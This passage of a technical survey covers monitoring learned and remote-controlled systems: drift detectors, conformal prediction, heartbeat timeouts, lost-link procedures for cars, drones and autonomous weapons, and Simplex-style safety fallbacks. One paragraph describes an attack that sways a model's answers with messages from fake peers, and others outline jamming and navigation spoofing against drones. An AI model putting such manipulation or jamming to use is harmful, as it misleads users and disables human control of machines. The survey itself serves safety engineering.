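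A correct alarm may also give little information about the cause. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that different kinds of abnormal image get heavily overlapping scores. A monitor may therefore fail to distinguish a dirty lens from a new type of object, although the two require different responses.

### Tests on a window of inputs

One dark image says little about whether the mix of inputs has changed, but a week of images can show it clearly. A two-sample test compares a window of recent inputs with a reference sample from training. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one quantity at a time, such as brightness. For each value *x*, it calculates the share of each sample at or below *x*, then takes the largest gap between the two shares:

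D = maximum over *x* of |F_reference(*x*) − F_recent(*x*)|

The result is a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution. With 1,000 reference images and 100 recent ones, a gap above about 0.14 has a p-value below 5%. If the share of night images rises from 10% to 60%, the gap is about 0.5, well above that limit. Using this limit to trigger an alarm gives a false-alarm rate of about 5% if the images are independent, but consecutive video frames are not.

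False alarms also accumulate over repeated tests. A monitor that tests 14 independent quantities a day at the 5% level has a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of at least one false alarm each day. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 14, which brings the daily chance below 5% but makes small real changes harder to detect.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard set of income records. One monitor used the population stability index (PSI), a common measure in credit scoring, which sorts values into bins and adds up (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*), where *a* is a bin's recent share and *e* its share in the reference data. When the data had not changed, this monitor raised an alarm on all 30 days at 50 records a day, on 29 days at 100 records, and on an average of 1.6 days at 200.

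Random variation can explain most of this. With ten bins and a large reference sample, the average PSI of unchanged data is about 9 divided by the number of recent records. That is 0.045 for 200 records and 0.18 for 50, just under the usual alarm threshold of 0.2. In Singh's study, a kernel-based test called MMD raised few false alarms at its default settings but missed nearly all the changes that Singh introduced. Singh reports that the Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms, but the counts in the paper's tables are the same with and without it.

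### Monitoring the error rate

If correct answers arrive soon after each prediction, a monitor can track the model's errors directly. Many drift detectors work this way, and two recent benchmarks compare them. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets with artificial changes, and SEED, STEPD and ABCD did best. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tested ten detectors on 16 datasets. None was best on every measure, and SEED was among those more prone to false alarms. The first benchmark tuned the detectors while the second used default settings, which may explain some of the difference in results.

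A detector's results also depend on the model it monitors. On one data stream, Iovine and colleagues found that the detector DDM averaged 238,456 examples between false alarms and missed 70% of real changes with one model, but averaged 1,408 examples and missed 40% with another. Another comparison, *What Changed?* (2026), found no setting at which DDM avoided false alarms on unchanged data. The detector ADWIN raised fewer false alarms but missed 60% of the changes in one synthetic stream.

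Benchmarks may also make detection look easier than it is. Cerqueira and colleagues first shuffled their datasets to remove any changes already present. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) set thresholds on shuffled data and applied them to real streams in their original order. On two of the streams, false-alarm rates were between 68% and 99%, largely because the streams contained real changes other than the kind under test. New thresholds based on the original order removed these alarms, but the detectors then detected almost nothing.

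### Harmless and harmful shifts

Many tests measure how much the inputs have changed, which can differ from how much accuracy has changed. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compared eight monitors on CIFAR-10.1, a set of small photographs that closely resembles a standard collection but causes classifiers to make more errors. With 50 unlabelled images, five of the monitors raised an alarm in only 4% to 12% of runs. Their false-alarm level was 10%, so they did about as well as chance.

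The best monitor, Detectron, raised an alarm in 83% of runs, and D3M, a method by Nguyen and colleagues, did so in 74%. Both look for disagreement between models. D3M samples many variants of the model's last layer, all consistent with the training data, and finds the one that disagrees most often with the model's predictions. It raises an alarm if this disagreement is higher than in 90% of samples of familiar data. Unlike Detectron, D3M does not need the training data during use, which matters for hospital records. D3M's results varied widely between runs on a small heart-disease dataset.

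Nguyen and colleagues also tested a harmless shift. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 and applied it to records from each later half-year. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, performance fell clearly, and all the monitors detected the change.

Disagreement is still an indirect sign of error, so D3M raises no alarm if all the variants make the same mistake. Like any monitor that relies only on unlabelled inputs, it also misses a pure concept shift.

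Error-based monitors can detect a concept shift, but may also raise alarms when only the inputs have changed. In *What Changed?*, this happened even with detectors calibrated to avoid false alarms. Such an alarm can make it seem that the model needs retraining, when it may only be receiving a larger share of difficult inputs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore counts a shift as harmful only if the model's loss rises too far above a set normal level. It tests for this over time, with a limit on the probability of a false alarm.

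### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each prediction a range or set of possible answers that has a stated probability of containing the correct one. Suppose a model predicts how many minutes a delivery robot needs for a trip. The developer holds back 99 trips from training and calculates the model's error on each. For 90% ranges, the developer takes the 90th smallest error, say 4 minutes, and reports each new prediction as plus or minus 4 minutes. With *n* held-back trips and a permitted miss rate *α*, the rank of the error to use is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

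The guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, which means every ordering of the 99 old trips and the new one is equally likely. The error on the new trip is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so 90% of the time it is among the 90 smallest. This holds even for a poor model, though its ranges will be wide.

Distribution shift violates exchangeability, so the usual coverage guarantee no longer applies. Suppose a model's prediction ranges contain the right answer for 93% of day trips and 63% of night trips. If 10% of trips are at night, overall coverage is 90%, the guaranteed level. If 60% are at night, coverage falls to 75%, and nothing in the ranges indicates the change.

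Weighted conformal prediction, from 2019, is one of several proposed repairs. It weights each old error by the ratio from importance weighting, so the larger errors on night trips count for more and widen the range. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that this restores the guarantee under covariate shift if the ratio is known. If the weights are estimated, coverage is only approximate, according to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025).

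The formulas in *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) also give the new input its own weight, paired with an infinite error. If that weight exceeds 10% of the total, a 90% range becomes unlimited, which is a useful warning that the old trips provide too little information about the new one.

*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes handling gradual drift by giving recent errors more weight. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) lists methods for label shift and others designed for the worst case among a set of possible distributions. When nobody can specify the shift, a 2023 result bounds the loss of coverage using a measure of the distance between the distributions.

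Weighting does not help if the inputs stay the same but the model's behaviour changes. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), an attacker adds messages from supposed peers that sway a model's answers. The questions do not change, so every weight is 1. Counting the messages as part of the input does not solve this, because the attacker can change them at any time, so there is no fixed distribution from which to calculate the weights.

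A monitor can also test exchangeability. If exchangeability holds, a new error is equally likely to rank high or low among the old ones. The monitor places imaginary bets on high ranks, at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. In that case, a starting stake of 1 has at most a 5% chance of growing to 20, however long monitoring continues, so reaching 20 justifies an alarm. This avoids the false alarms that build up when a test is repeated daily. *WATCH* (2025) combines this kind of monitor with weighted conformal prediction, which can allow for some shifts.

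### Heartbeats and timeouts

When a component stops or a link breaks, the receiver has no input to examine. Engineers therefore make components send short messages, called heartbeats, at regular intervals. The receiver restarts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout, the receiver treats the sender as lost.

When messages stop arriving, the sender may have crashed, its processor may be overloaded, or the network may be congested. If engineers know the longest possible delay, they can detect crashes reliably by setting the timeout just above it. Without such a limit, no timeout can distinguish a crashed sender from a slow one. In 1996, Chandra and Toueg's *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* proposed that software should work with detectors that make mistakes. One version of their theory requires the detector to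 eventually suspect every crashed machine permanently and stop suspecting working ones, but sets no deadline for either.

Practical systems have deadlines. Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026), in *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?*, compared 13 detectors on four computers in Sweden, Poland and Belgium. The table shows the lowest false-alarm rate among the detectors they replayed on recorded traffic, at ten heartbeats a second and with no crashes. The paper gives no unit, but the values fit a rate per second. The last column is an illustrative calculation of how far a shuttle travels at 25 km/h before it detects a lost link.

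| Longest detection time | False alarms per second | Average time between false alarms | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 7.27 | 0.14 seconds | 0.7 m |
| 200 ms | 0.047 | 21 seconds | 1.4 m |
| 500 ms | 0.0058 | 3 minutes | 3.5 m |
| 2,000 ms | 0.00021 | 79 minutes | 14 m |

A short timeout interrupts a working system, while a long one lets it act on stale information. A 100 ms timeout does not exceed the usual interval between heartbeats, so the slightest delay triggers a false alarm. Sending 100 heartbeats a second reduced the false-alarm rate at this timeout from 7.27 to 0.072, but the higher frequency brought no improvement when the timeout was 500 ms.

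Rare long delays limit what any timeout can achieve. In one recording with 100 heartbeats a second, 99.9% of the gaps were shorter than about 67 ms, but one lasted 219.7 seconds and caused a false alarm. A timeout long enough to avoid it would let the shuttle travel about 1.5 km on old instructions. The computers in the recording were stationary, so the figures may be too optimistic for vehicles on mobile networks.

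Some detectors adjust to the network. *Robust Failure Detection Architecture for Large Scale Distributed Systems* (2009) describes the φ detector, which records past heartbeat arrival times and gives a level of suspicion instead of a yes or no. If past gaps suggest that only 1 heartbeat in 1,000 would be this late, φ is 3. One program can then slow down when φ reaches 3, and another can stop when it reaches 8. Because φ is estimated from past data, a sudden change in network delays can make it inaccurate, much as a shift in data can make a model inaccurate. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, a detector called 2W, which uses both a long history and the latest heartbeat, did best more often than any other detector at limits of 500 ms and above.

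Other machines can help confirm a loss. In *Lifeguard* (2017), the timeout starts long and shortens as other group members independently report the same suspicion. A machine whose own connection is faulty receives few such reports, so it waits longer before declaring the others dead.

A heartbeat only shows that the part sending it is still running. The robot's camera software could send heartbeats on time while it repeats an old image, and a processor in a training cluster can respond normally while it returns wrong numbers. To catch such silent failures, the system has to check the data, for example by comparing readings from two sensors.

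## What happens when the communication link is lost

The receiver treats the link as lost when a timeout expires, but a poor link can cause harm well before that. Messages may arrive late, some may go missing, or the connection may stop completely.

If a person driving a car from a control room sees its video 250 milliseconds late, a car travelling at 50 km/h has moved 3.5 metres since the camera recorded the image. It moves further before the driver's response reaches the brakes. Because the images are old, the driver may also correct the steering too far, then overcorrect in the other direction. Driving more slowly reduces both effects.

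Scattered loss leaves gaps, but the messages that do arrive are recent. If one video frame in twenty goes missing, the next frame replaces it a fraction of a second later. A missing command can matter more, so engineers usually make the sender repeat each command until the receiver confirms it. Repetition doesn't help in a complete outage, when the machine gets no instructions and the operator can't see what it is doing.

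### Estimating a system's state when messages go missing

In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2004), Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues worked out how much scattered loss an estimator can tolerate. A Kalman filter predicts a system's state from a model, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. One intended application was a sensor network that tracks a vehicle over unreliable radio links. They treated long delays as losses because a measurement must arrive in time to be useful for control.

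Take a system with a single changing quantity, such as the tilt of a self-balancing robot. At each step, the system multiplies any error in the estimate by *a*, and random disturbances add a variance of *Q*. If no message arrives, the filter can only carry its last estimate forward. The expected squared error *P* then becomes:

*P*(next) = *a*² × *P* + *Q*

When a message does arrive, the correction keeps the next value of *P* below *a*²*R* + *Q*, where *R* is the variance of the measurement noise. Growth therefore comes only from the steps without a message. If messages arrive with probability *λ*, those steps have probability 1 − *λ*, and the average of *P* stays bounded only if (1 − *λ*) × *a*² is below 1. Rearranged, the condition is:

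*λ* > 1 − 1/*a*²

For *a* = 1.25, the limit is 1 − 1/1.5625, or 36% of messages. Sinopoli and colleagues simulated such a system and found that the error grew dramatically when 30% of messages arrived, but not when 40% did. In systems with several interacting quantities, the limit is at least the value given by the formula and may be higher. A similar limit applies when the link also carries the commands.

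The result that a system can tolerate losing almost two-thirds of its messages assumes that losses are independent, but in an outage, consecutive messages are lost. During a gap of *n* steps, the squared error grows roughly like *a* to the power 2*n*. With *a* = 1.25, it is about 87 times larger after 10 steps and 7,500 times larger after 20, which is two seconds at ten steps a second.

An average delivery rate does not show whether messages were lost independently or in a single outage. If 99% of messages arrive over an hour and losses are independent, the chance of losing any particular ten messages in a row is 1 in 10²⁰. But the same delivery rate could result from one 36-second outage.

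Mo and Sinopoli (2012), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, analysed losses that come in runs, using a model in which the link switches between a good and a bad state. In the simplest case, every message arrives in the good state and none in the bad one. If the bad state continues from one step to the next with probability *s*, the average squared error stays bounded only if *s* × *a*² is below 1, however rare outages are. For *a* = 1.25, *s* must be below 0.64, so outages must last fewer than 2.8 steps on average.

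The average error can also be a poor guide to safety, because a few very long outages may account for most of it. Shi, Epstein and Murray (2010) instead studied the probability that the error stays within a given bound, in *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network*. For a warehouse robot, this could be the probability that its estimated position is accurate to within half a metre. Once the error exceeds what the task allows, the machine needs a planned response that does not depend on the link.

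### Remote driving and the emergency stop

In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes a car from a distance in real time. This differs from remote assistance, in which staff advise a car that continues to drive itself. If a remotely driven car has no automated driving system, nobody is driving it once the link fails. Many designs therefore make the car brake to a stop immediately.

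Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated this response with another vehicle close behind. They took about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of a straight urban road with a 50 km/h speed limit. In each scene, the vehicle in front lost its connection and braked in a straight line, either at 3.41 m/s², which they chose as a compromise between ordinary and emergency braking, or at half that rate.

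The following driver reacted after 0 to 2.5 seconds. In one version, the driver then braked at a constant 3.41 m/s². The other version used the intelligent driver model, a traffic-flow model that adjusts braking to the gap and the speeds. The table gives the share of scenes that ended in a collision.

| Reaction time | Front brakes at 3.41 m/s², constant braking behind | Front brakes at 3.41 m/s², intelligent driver model behind | Front brakes at half that rate, constant braking behind | Front brakes at half that rate, intelligent driver model behind |
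|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.92% | 0.92% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1.0 s | 8.06% | 8.74% | 1.13% | 1.13% |
| 1.5 s | 27.44% | 46.65% | 6.24% | 7.19% |
| 2.0 s | 49.04% | 73.09% | 19.12% | 34.96% |
| 2.5 s | 65.13% | 86.09% | 37.44% | 82.63% |

The longer reaction times are realistic. Brettin and colleagues cite one study that uses 2 seconds for the "overwhelming majority" of drivers and a US highway association that uses 2.5 seconds.

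If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, they need the same distance to stop once they start braking. The gap between them must therefore cover the distance the second car travels before its driver reacts, which is about 28 metres at 50 km/h with a 2-second reaction time. Harder braking by both drivers doesn't shorten this gap. When Brettin and colleagues raised the deceleration to 6.5 m/s² for both vehicles, with a 1-second reaction time, the intelligent driver model still produced collisions in 10.25% of scenes.

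Gentler braking reduces the danger of a collision from behind. If the car in front brakes at half the rate, the same calculation requires a gap of only about 7 metres. But that car then travels 57 metres before it stops, instead of 28, with nobody watching the road ahead, which increases the danger in front. Without automatic steering, it may also leave its lane.

The percentages are shares of starting scenes, not the frequency of real crashes. Many scenes are successive moments from the same pair of vehicles, and the simulation does not include how often links fail or how often someone follows closely. It also omits automatic emergency braking in the second car, which could prevent many of the collisions. The study does show that an immediate stop can cause a crash in ordinary traffic. Brettin and colleagues argue that such crashes would add to existing ones, because human drivers rarely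 brake this hard without a visible reason.

Continuing without a driver would be worse, and common driver-assistance features cannot adequately replace one. Lane-keeping features need someone to supervise them, while automatic emergency braking only reduces the harm from an imminent collision. Another approach shows the operator a "free corridor", the path the car would follow if the link failed, and the operator keeps it clear of obstacles. A short corridor requires nearly full braking, which again risks a collision from behind, while a long one may be impossible to keep clear on a winding or crowded road. A pedestrian can also step into the corridor after the link has failed.

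### An operational design domain for remote driving

Losing the communication link can leave a remotely driven car with nothing on board that can reliably bring it to a minimal risk condition. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*. Companies often present remote driving as a way to handle places that an automated car can't. Suppose an automated car reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain, and a remote operator takes over. If the link fails halfway through, the operator can no longer control the car, and its automated system wasn't designed for roadworks.

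Brettin and colleagues propose a separate operational design domain for remote operation. A person may drive or assist the car remotely only where the car could still complete an adequate minimal risk manoeuvre without a connection. The automated driving system can perform this manoeuvre within its own domain. Outside that domain, the car needs a dedicated system that can perceive the surroundings and stop the car with acceptable risk.

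In one example, the automated driving system can use a highway in dry weather but not in rain. The dedicated system can still complete the manoeuvre in rain, so a remote operator may take over when rain starts. Neither system can handle snow, so the authorities might permit the car to operate in summer but not in winter. The car also has to detect when it is about to leave the permitted conditions. If it leaves them without detecting this, a lost link may again leave it without a reliable response.

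The more common approach is to choose routes by measured network quality. This can make outages rarer, but a manufacturer doesn't control the phone masts or the number of people using them. The proposal reduces the harm an outage causes, so engineers would no longer have to prove that the connection is almost perfectly reliable. Route measurements would still help avoid interruptions.

A remotely driven car that can find a safe place to stop when it loses its link needs much of the technology that remote driving was supposed to make unnecessary. Brettin and colleagues concede that such a car is in effect a Level 4 system, meaning that it can reach a minimal risk condition without a human driver. A car that can't drive through roadworks may still be able to stop safely among them, because stopping takes a few seconds and tens of metres, whereas finishing the trip may require it to interpret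 hand signals or choose between temporary lanes. However, Brettin and colleagues did not build or test a system that stops this way.

One of the authors works for Vay, which operates remotely driven cars. The British guide BSI Flex 1886, which Brettin and colleagues quote, similarly calls for enough on-board self-driving ability to complete a minimal risk manoeuvre when the link fails. It warns that simply braking in a straight line is unlikely to be low-risk in many situations.

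### Lost-link procedures for aircraft and drones

An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, and a hovering drone uses up its battery. Operators of uncrewed aircraft therefore program a lost-link procedure before take-off. The aircraft may hold its position or circle, return to a chosen point, or land. A common sequence is to hold briefly in case the link recovers, then return, and land early if the battery runs low.

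Software that flies a drone home after it loses its link has to compare the remaining energy with the energy the return will need in the current wind. Suppose a drone loses its link 3 km from home with 8 minutes of battery left (illustrative figures). At an airspeed of 10 m/s, it can return in 5 minutes in still air. Against a headwind of 5 m/s, the trip takes 10 minutes, so the drone comes down after covering 2.4 km. A procedure based only on distance would fail in this case.

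A drone that flies straight home after losing its link can meet a crane or a hill, so it may have to climb first. The surroundings may also have changed since take-off. If the operator launched the drone from a boat, for example, the stored home point may now be open water. Landing immediately avoids a long flight without supervision, but the drone could come down on a road or in a crowd. Air traffic controllers need to know the procedure in advance because they can't redirect the drone and have to keep other aircraft away from it.

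Jamming makes outages more likely at the worst moments because an opponent chooses when to jam. This also violates the assumption that losses are independent. A jammer transmits noise on the drone's frequency so that the receiver can't pick out the operator's signal. In open space, signal strength falls with the square of distance. If an operator is 5 km from a drone and a jammer of equal power is 500 metres away, the jammer's signal is 100 times stronger at the drone. Frequency hopping and directional antennas can reduce the effect. An optical fibre between drone and operator avoids radio, but it can snag or break.

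An attack that cuts a drone's communication link may also remove the position information that its lost-link procedure needs. Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, which makes them easy to jam. A drone that loses both its link and its position can't reliably fly home. Sending false navigation signals, known as spoofing, can be worse, because the drone may carry out its return procedure normally but arrive at the wrong place.

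A drone can continue for a while with motion sensors alone, but their small errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½ × 0.01 × *t*² metres after *t* seconds, which is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. A camera can limit this drift if on-board software recognises landmarks or compares the ground with a stored map. The drone then depends on a vision model, which may lose accuracy at night or over snow.

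On-board software can also continue the task. For instance, a drone inspecting a pipeline could finish its route and save the images for later. Tracking software can keep a camera on an object that the operator selected before the link failed. If it switches to a similar object nearby, the operator can no longer correct the mistake, which could kill someone if the drone is armed.

### Weapons that lose contact with their operators

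The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out US policy on such weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only targets that an operator has selected.

The original directive, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012, had an explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications failed or deteriorated, such a weapon was not to select and engage new targets by itself. It could still engage targets that an authorised human operator had already selected.

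The 2023 directive no longer contains this sentence. It requires weapons to complete an engagement within a time frame, a geographic area and other limits consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The revision drops the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person (Human Rights Watch, 2023), so another program can't supply the input.

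A weapon that loses its link can continue without contact if it stays within its limits, but it has to stop the engagement if it exceeds them and can't reach an operator. Part of the old rule remains in the definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon whose design lets it choose new targets when its link fails would count as autonomous and would need approval from senior officials unless an exemption applied.

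Several exemptions cover "operator-supervised" weapons, such as those that defend a base against incoming missiles. By definition, these are designed so that an operator can intervene and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable, even after a failure. But an operator who is elsewhere can intervene only while the link works. The directive lists degraded communications among the causes of failure but gives no specific procedure for an outage.

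It also makes clear that minimising failures does not mean reducing risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets". A weapon that holds its fire after losing contact would be fail-safe in the engineering sense, but the directive does not make this the general rule. The Pentagon weighs the risk of an unintended attack against the risk of failing the mission.

This policy may already have changed. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, mentions a presidential memorandum from early June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. That period ended in early September.

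Supporters of greater autonomy argue that a weapon that needs a constant link will be useless in a major war. An article in War on the Rocks calls autonomous weapons "increasingly critical" as US forces prepare to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. It argues that people exercise judgement when they authorise force before launch, and that existing conventional weapons don't have continuous human oversight either. A rule that every weapon must stop when it loses contact would also let an enemy disable weapons with a jammer.

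Human Rights Watch observes that the directive itself lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and coding errors, as well as degraded communications, as possible causes of failure. Several can occur together. For example, an enemy who jams the link may also use decoys, and the operator then can't see that the weapon has chosen the wrong target.

Much of the disagreement depends on how long a decision made before launch remains valid. Little may change in the minute a missile takes to reach a chosen ship. But if a weapon searches for 30 minutes, civilians may enter an area that was empty when the commander approved the attack, since a vehicle at 60 km/h can travel 30 km in that time. Limits on the search's duration and area reduce this risk, but they don't let anyone cancel the attack after a surrender or a ceasefire. Relying on the earlier decision is therefore much easier to justify for a short flight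 to a selected target than for a long search.

Official statements leave some uncertainty about how much autonomy the Pentagon intends to allow. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries the Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. According to the doctrine, AI will initiate actions in some systems while people monitor them, and future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which is consistent with the doctrine if the official was describing current practice. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds that there is still no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". Monitoring requires communication, so a system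 that people supervise at launch can become unsupervised during an outage.

### Computation on board or at a distance

Designers of civilian robots also have to choose whether a robot continues or stops when it loses contact, though the stakes are lower. A delivery robot whose perception and planning run on a remote server cannot continue when the network fails. Running them on board allows it to continue, but then nobody can stop it remotely during the outage. If the robot instead stops whenever it loses contact, the operator can stop it in an emergency by turning off the transmitter, but anyone with a jammer can also stop it.

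On-board computation also uses power and space. Brettin and colleagues note that keeping an automated driving system on standby during remote driving takes considerable energy. A small robot may have room only for a less capable model than the one on its server. During an outage, no operator can notice that model's mistakes.

Designers can compromise by giving the machine permission to operate that expires unless renewed. Suppose the server renews a delivery robot's permission every second, and the robot may continue for 5 seconds after the last renewal. At 1.5 m/s, it travels at most 7.5 metres without contact. With a limit of 10 minutes, it could cross a large area without coverage, but it might also travel 900 metres while an operator tries and fails to stop it.

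The permission can also depend on the action. A robot might be allowed to keep avoiding obstacles and finish crossing a road, but not to start another delivery. The 2012 weapons rule made a similar distinction between targets an operator had already selected and new ones. Designers have to decide in advance which actions the machine should finish, because a robot halfway across a railway line, for example, should not stop immediately.

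## How systems switch to a safe fallback

Detecting a change helps only if the system has something safer to do and switches to it in time. A moving car that brakes hard only one metre before a wall will still hit it, even if the brakes work. The right moment to switch depends on speed, grip and other conditions, which may have just changed.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for this switch is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, today often a neural network, does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. A high-assurance controller may be slower or more cautious, but it is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the system safe. A decision module chooses between them.

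In each control cycle, the high-performance controller proposes an action, such as a steering command. The decision module predicts where the action would take the system and checks whether the simple controller could still recover from there. If it could, the system carries out the action. Otherwise, the module discards the action and hands control to the simple controller, which can still recover because the previous action passed the same check.

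This argument holds no matter how the high-performance controller fails, provided that the prediction is accurate, the sensors report the true state, and the simple controller behaves as it did in the proof. Engineers call this supervision during operation "runtime assurance". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents it as a practical complement to testing and verification, because completely verifying realistic learned systems is still infeasible.

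### The recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the simple controller can bring the system back to safety without breaking a safety limit on the way. It is smaller than the set of states that are currently safe. A robot 3 m from a wall and moving toward it at 10 m/s hasn't hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the collision.

For example, a robot might travel at 10 m/s, need 0.2 seconds to switch controllers and brake at 4 m/s². It would cover 2 m during the switch and 10² / (2 × 4), or 12.5 m, while braking, so the decision module must trigger the switch at least 14.5 m before an obstacle. If a wet surface halves the braking to 2 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 25 m and the module must trigger the switch at least 27 m before the obstacle.

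If the module keeps the dry switch point on the wet surface, the robot hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. The engineers' proof was correct for dry ground, but it doesn't cover wet ground, which is the change the fallback should guard against. They could always assume wet ground, but the robot would then brake for obstacles 27 m away on dry days too. Alternatively, the robot could estimate the grip and slow down when it is poor, though its safety would then depend on that estimate. At 7.2 m/s, it can stop within 14.5 m even on the wet surface.

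### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function expresses a region of this kind as a formula. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, define it as a function *h* of the system's state that is zero or more inside the safe set. At every point in the set, some available action must keep *h* from falling faster than a limit that tightens as *h* approaches zero. Distance to the obstacle doesn't qualify, because at high speed no action can slow its fall enough. For the braking robot, ignoring the switching delay, a suitable function is:

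*h* = *d* − *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed and *a* the maximum braking deceleration. Suppose *h* may fall by at most its own value per second. At 10 m/s on dry ground, when the robot is 22.5 m from the obstacle, *h* is 10 and the robot may keep its speed. At 17.5 m it must brake at 2 m/s² or more, and at 12.5 m, where *h* reaches zero, it must brake fully.

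A safety filter enforces this condition while changing the high-performance controller's command as little as possible, so the robot slows gradually. A Simplex module leaves the command unchanged until the robot is at risk of being unable to recover, then switches fully to the fallback controller. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues prefer Simplex for small on-board computers. They point out that a filter can switch on and off rapidly near the boundary, which wears out motors, and that its calculation may finish late or find no permissible command.

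The wet surface lowers *a*, which shrinks the region. For the robot at 10 m/s and 14.5 m from the obstacle, *h* drops from 2 to −10.5, so the robot is now outside the region even though its speed and position have not changed.

A different fallback may still work. In the simplest calculation, moving 2 m to one side at 2 m/s² takes about 1.4 seconds and 14 m of forward travel, while stopping takes 25 m. Kim and colleagues therefore propose a filter that simulates several fallback manoeuvres in parallel and selects one that stays within the safety limits. They report that it was safer than the methods they compared it with in simulations that included highway driving with abrupt changes in friction.

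The filter simulates each manoeuvre only for a limited time, so a manoeuvre that passes may still lead, a few seconds later, to a situation with no safe way out. Kim and colleagues reserve the term "backup policy" for a fallback that reaches a state the system can maintain indefinitely. The simulations also use the current model of the vehicle, so they account for a slippery road only once the model includes its effects.

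### From proof to physical robot

Experiments by Jäger and colleagues show that a proved switch point can be far from a safe one. Their wheeled robot had to stay within 1 m of a path, as a delivery robot must on a pavement. To imitate a faulty high-performance controller, they reversed its steering commands. They first simulated 4,000 runs using the same equations as in the proof, with the decision module looking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead. In these runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m from the path.

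They then repeated the test both in a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise and on the physical robot. The table gives the largest distance from circular paths.

| Look-ahead | Realistic simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

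With a look-ahead of ten steps, which had seemed sufficient in the realistic simulation, the physical robot broke the 1 m limit three times. Only a look-ahead of 15 steps kept it within the limit in every configuration. At 15 steps, the simple controllers took control 70 times without a violation. If the takeovers were independent, that record is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4%.

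The longer look-ahead is a margin found by trial, so the original proof doesn't cover it, and a smoother surface might need a larger one. Jäger and colleagues suggest including wheel slip, motor delay and acceleration limits in the analysis instead. For bends, their software already calculates a recoverable region in advance for each range of path curvature, and during operation uses only the regions that match the path ahead. Engineers could treat wet and dry ground in the same way, but only for conditions they analysed beforehand.

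### Ladders of reduced modes

Many systems try several fallbacks in order of capability. *JW-ASTClaw* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a sequence for a solar telescope in China. Normally, a remote language model decides what to observe, with advice from three software agents that check image quality, clouds and solar activity.

| Level | What decides | When it takes over |
|---|---|---|
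| 0 | Remote language model | Normal operation |
| 1 | Language model on a local computer, with plain data summaries from the agents | The remote model is unreachable |
| 2 | The telescope's original rule-based scheduler | The local model also fails |
| 3 | A human observer | Final fallback |

A health monitor repeatedly calls the remote model. After three failures in a row, each with a timeout of 5 seconds, the telescope moves to level 1. The whole change takes less than a minute. A single successful call returns the telescope to level 0. The agents can produce their data summaries without a language model in under 100 milliseconds.

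Tong and colleagues had not yet benchmarked the local model because the station lacked the necessary graphics hardware. The missing benchmark matters because they plan, for security, to cut the telescope off from outside networks in regular service. The local model would then make the normal decisions rather than serve only as a fallback.

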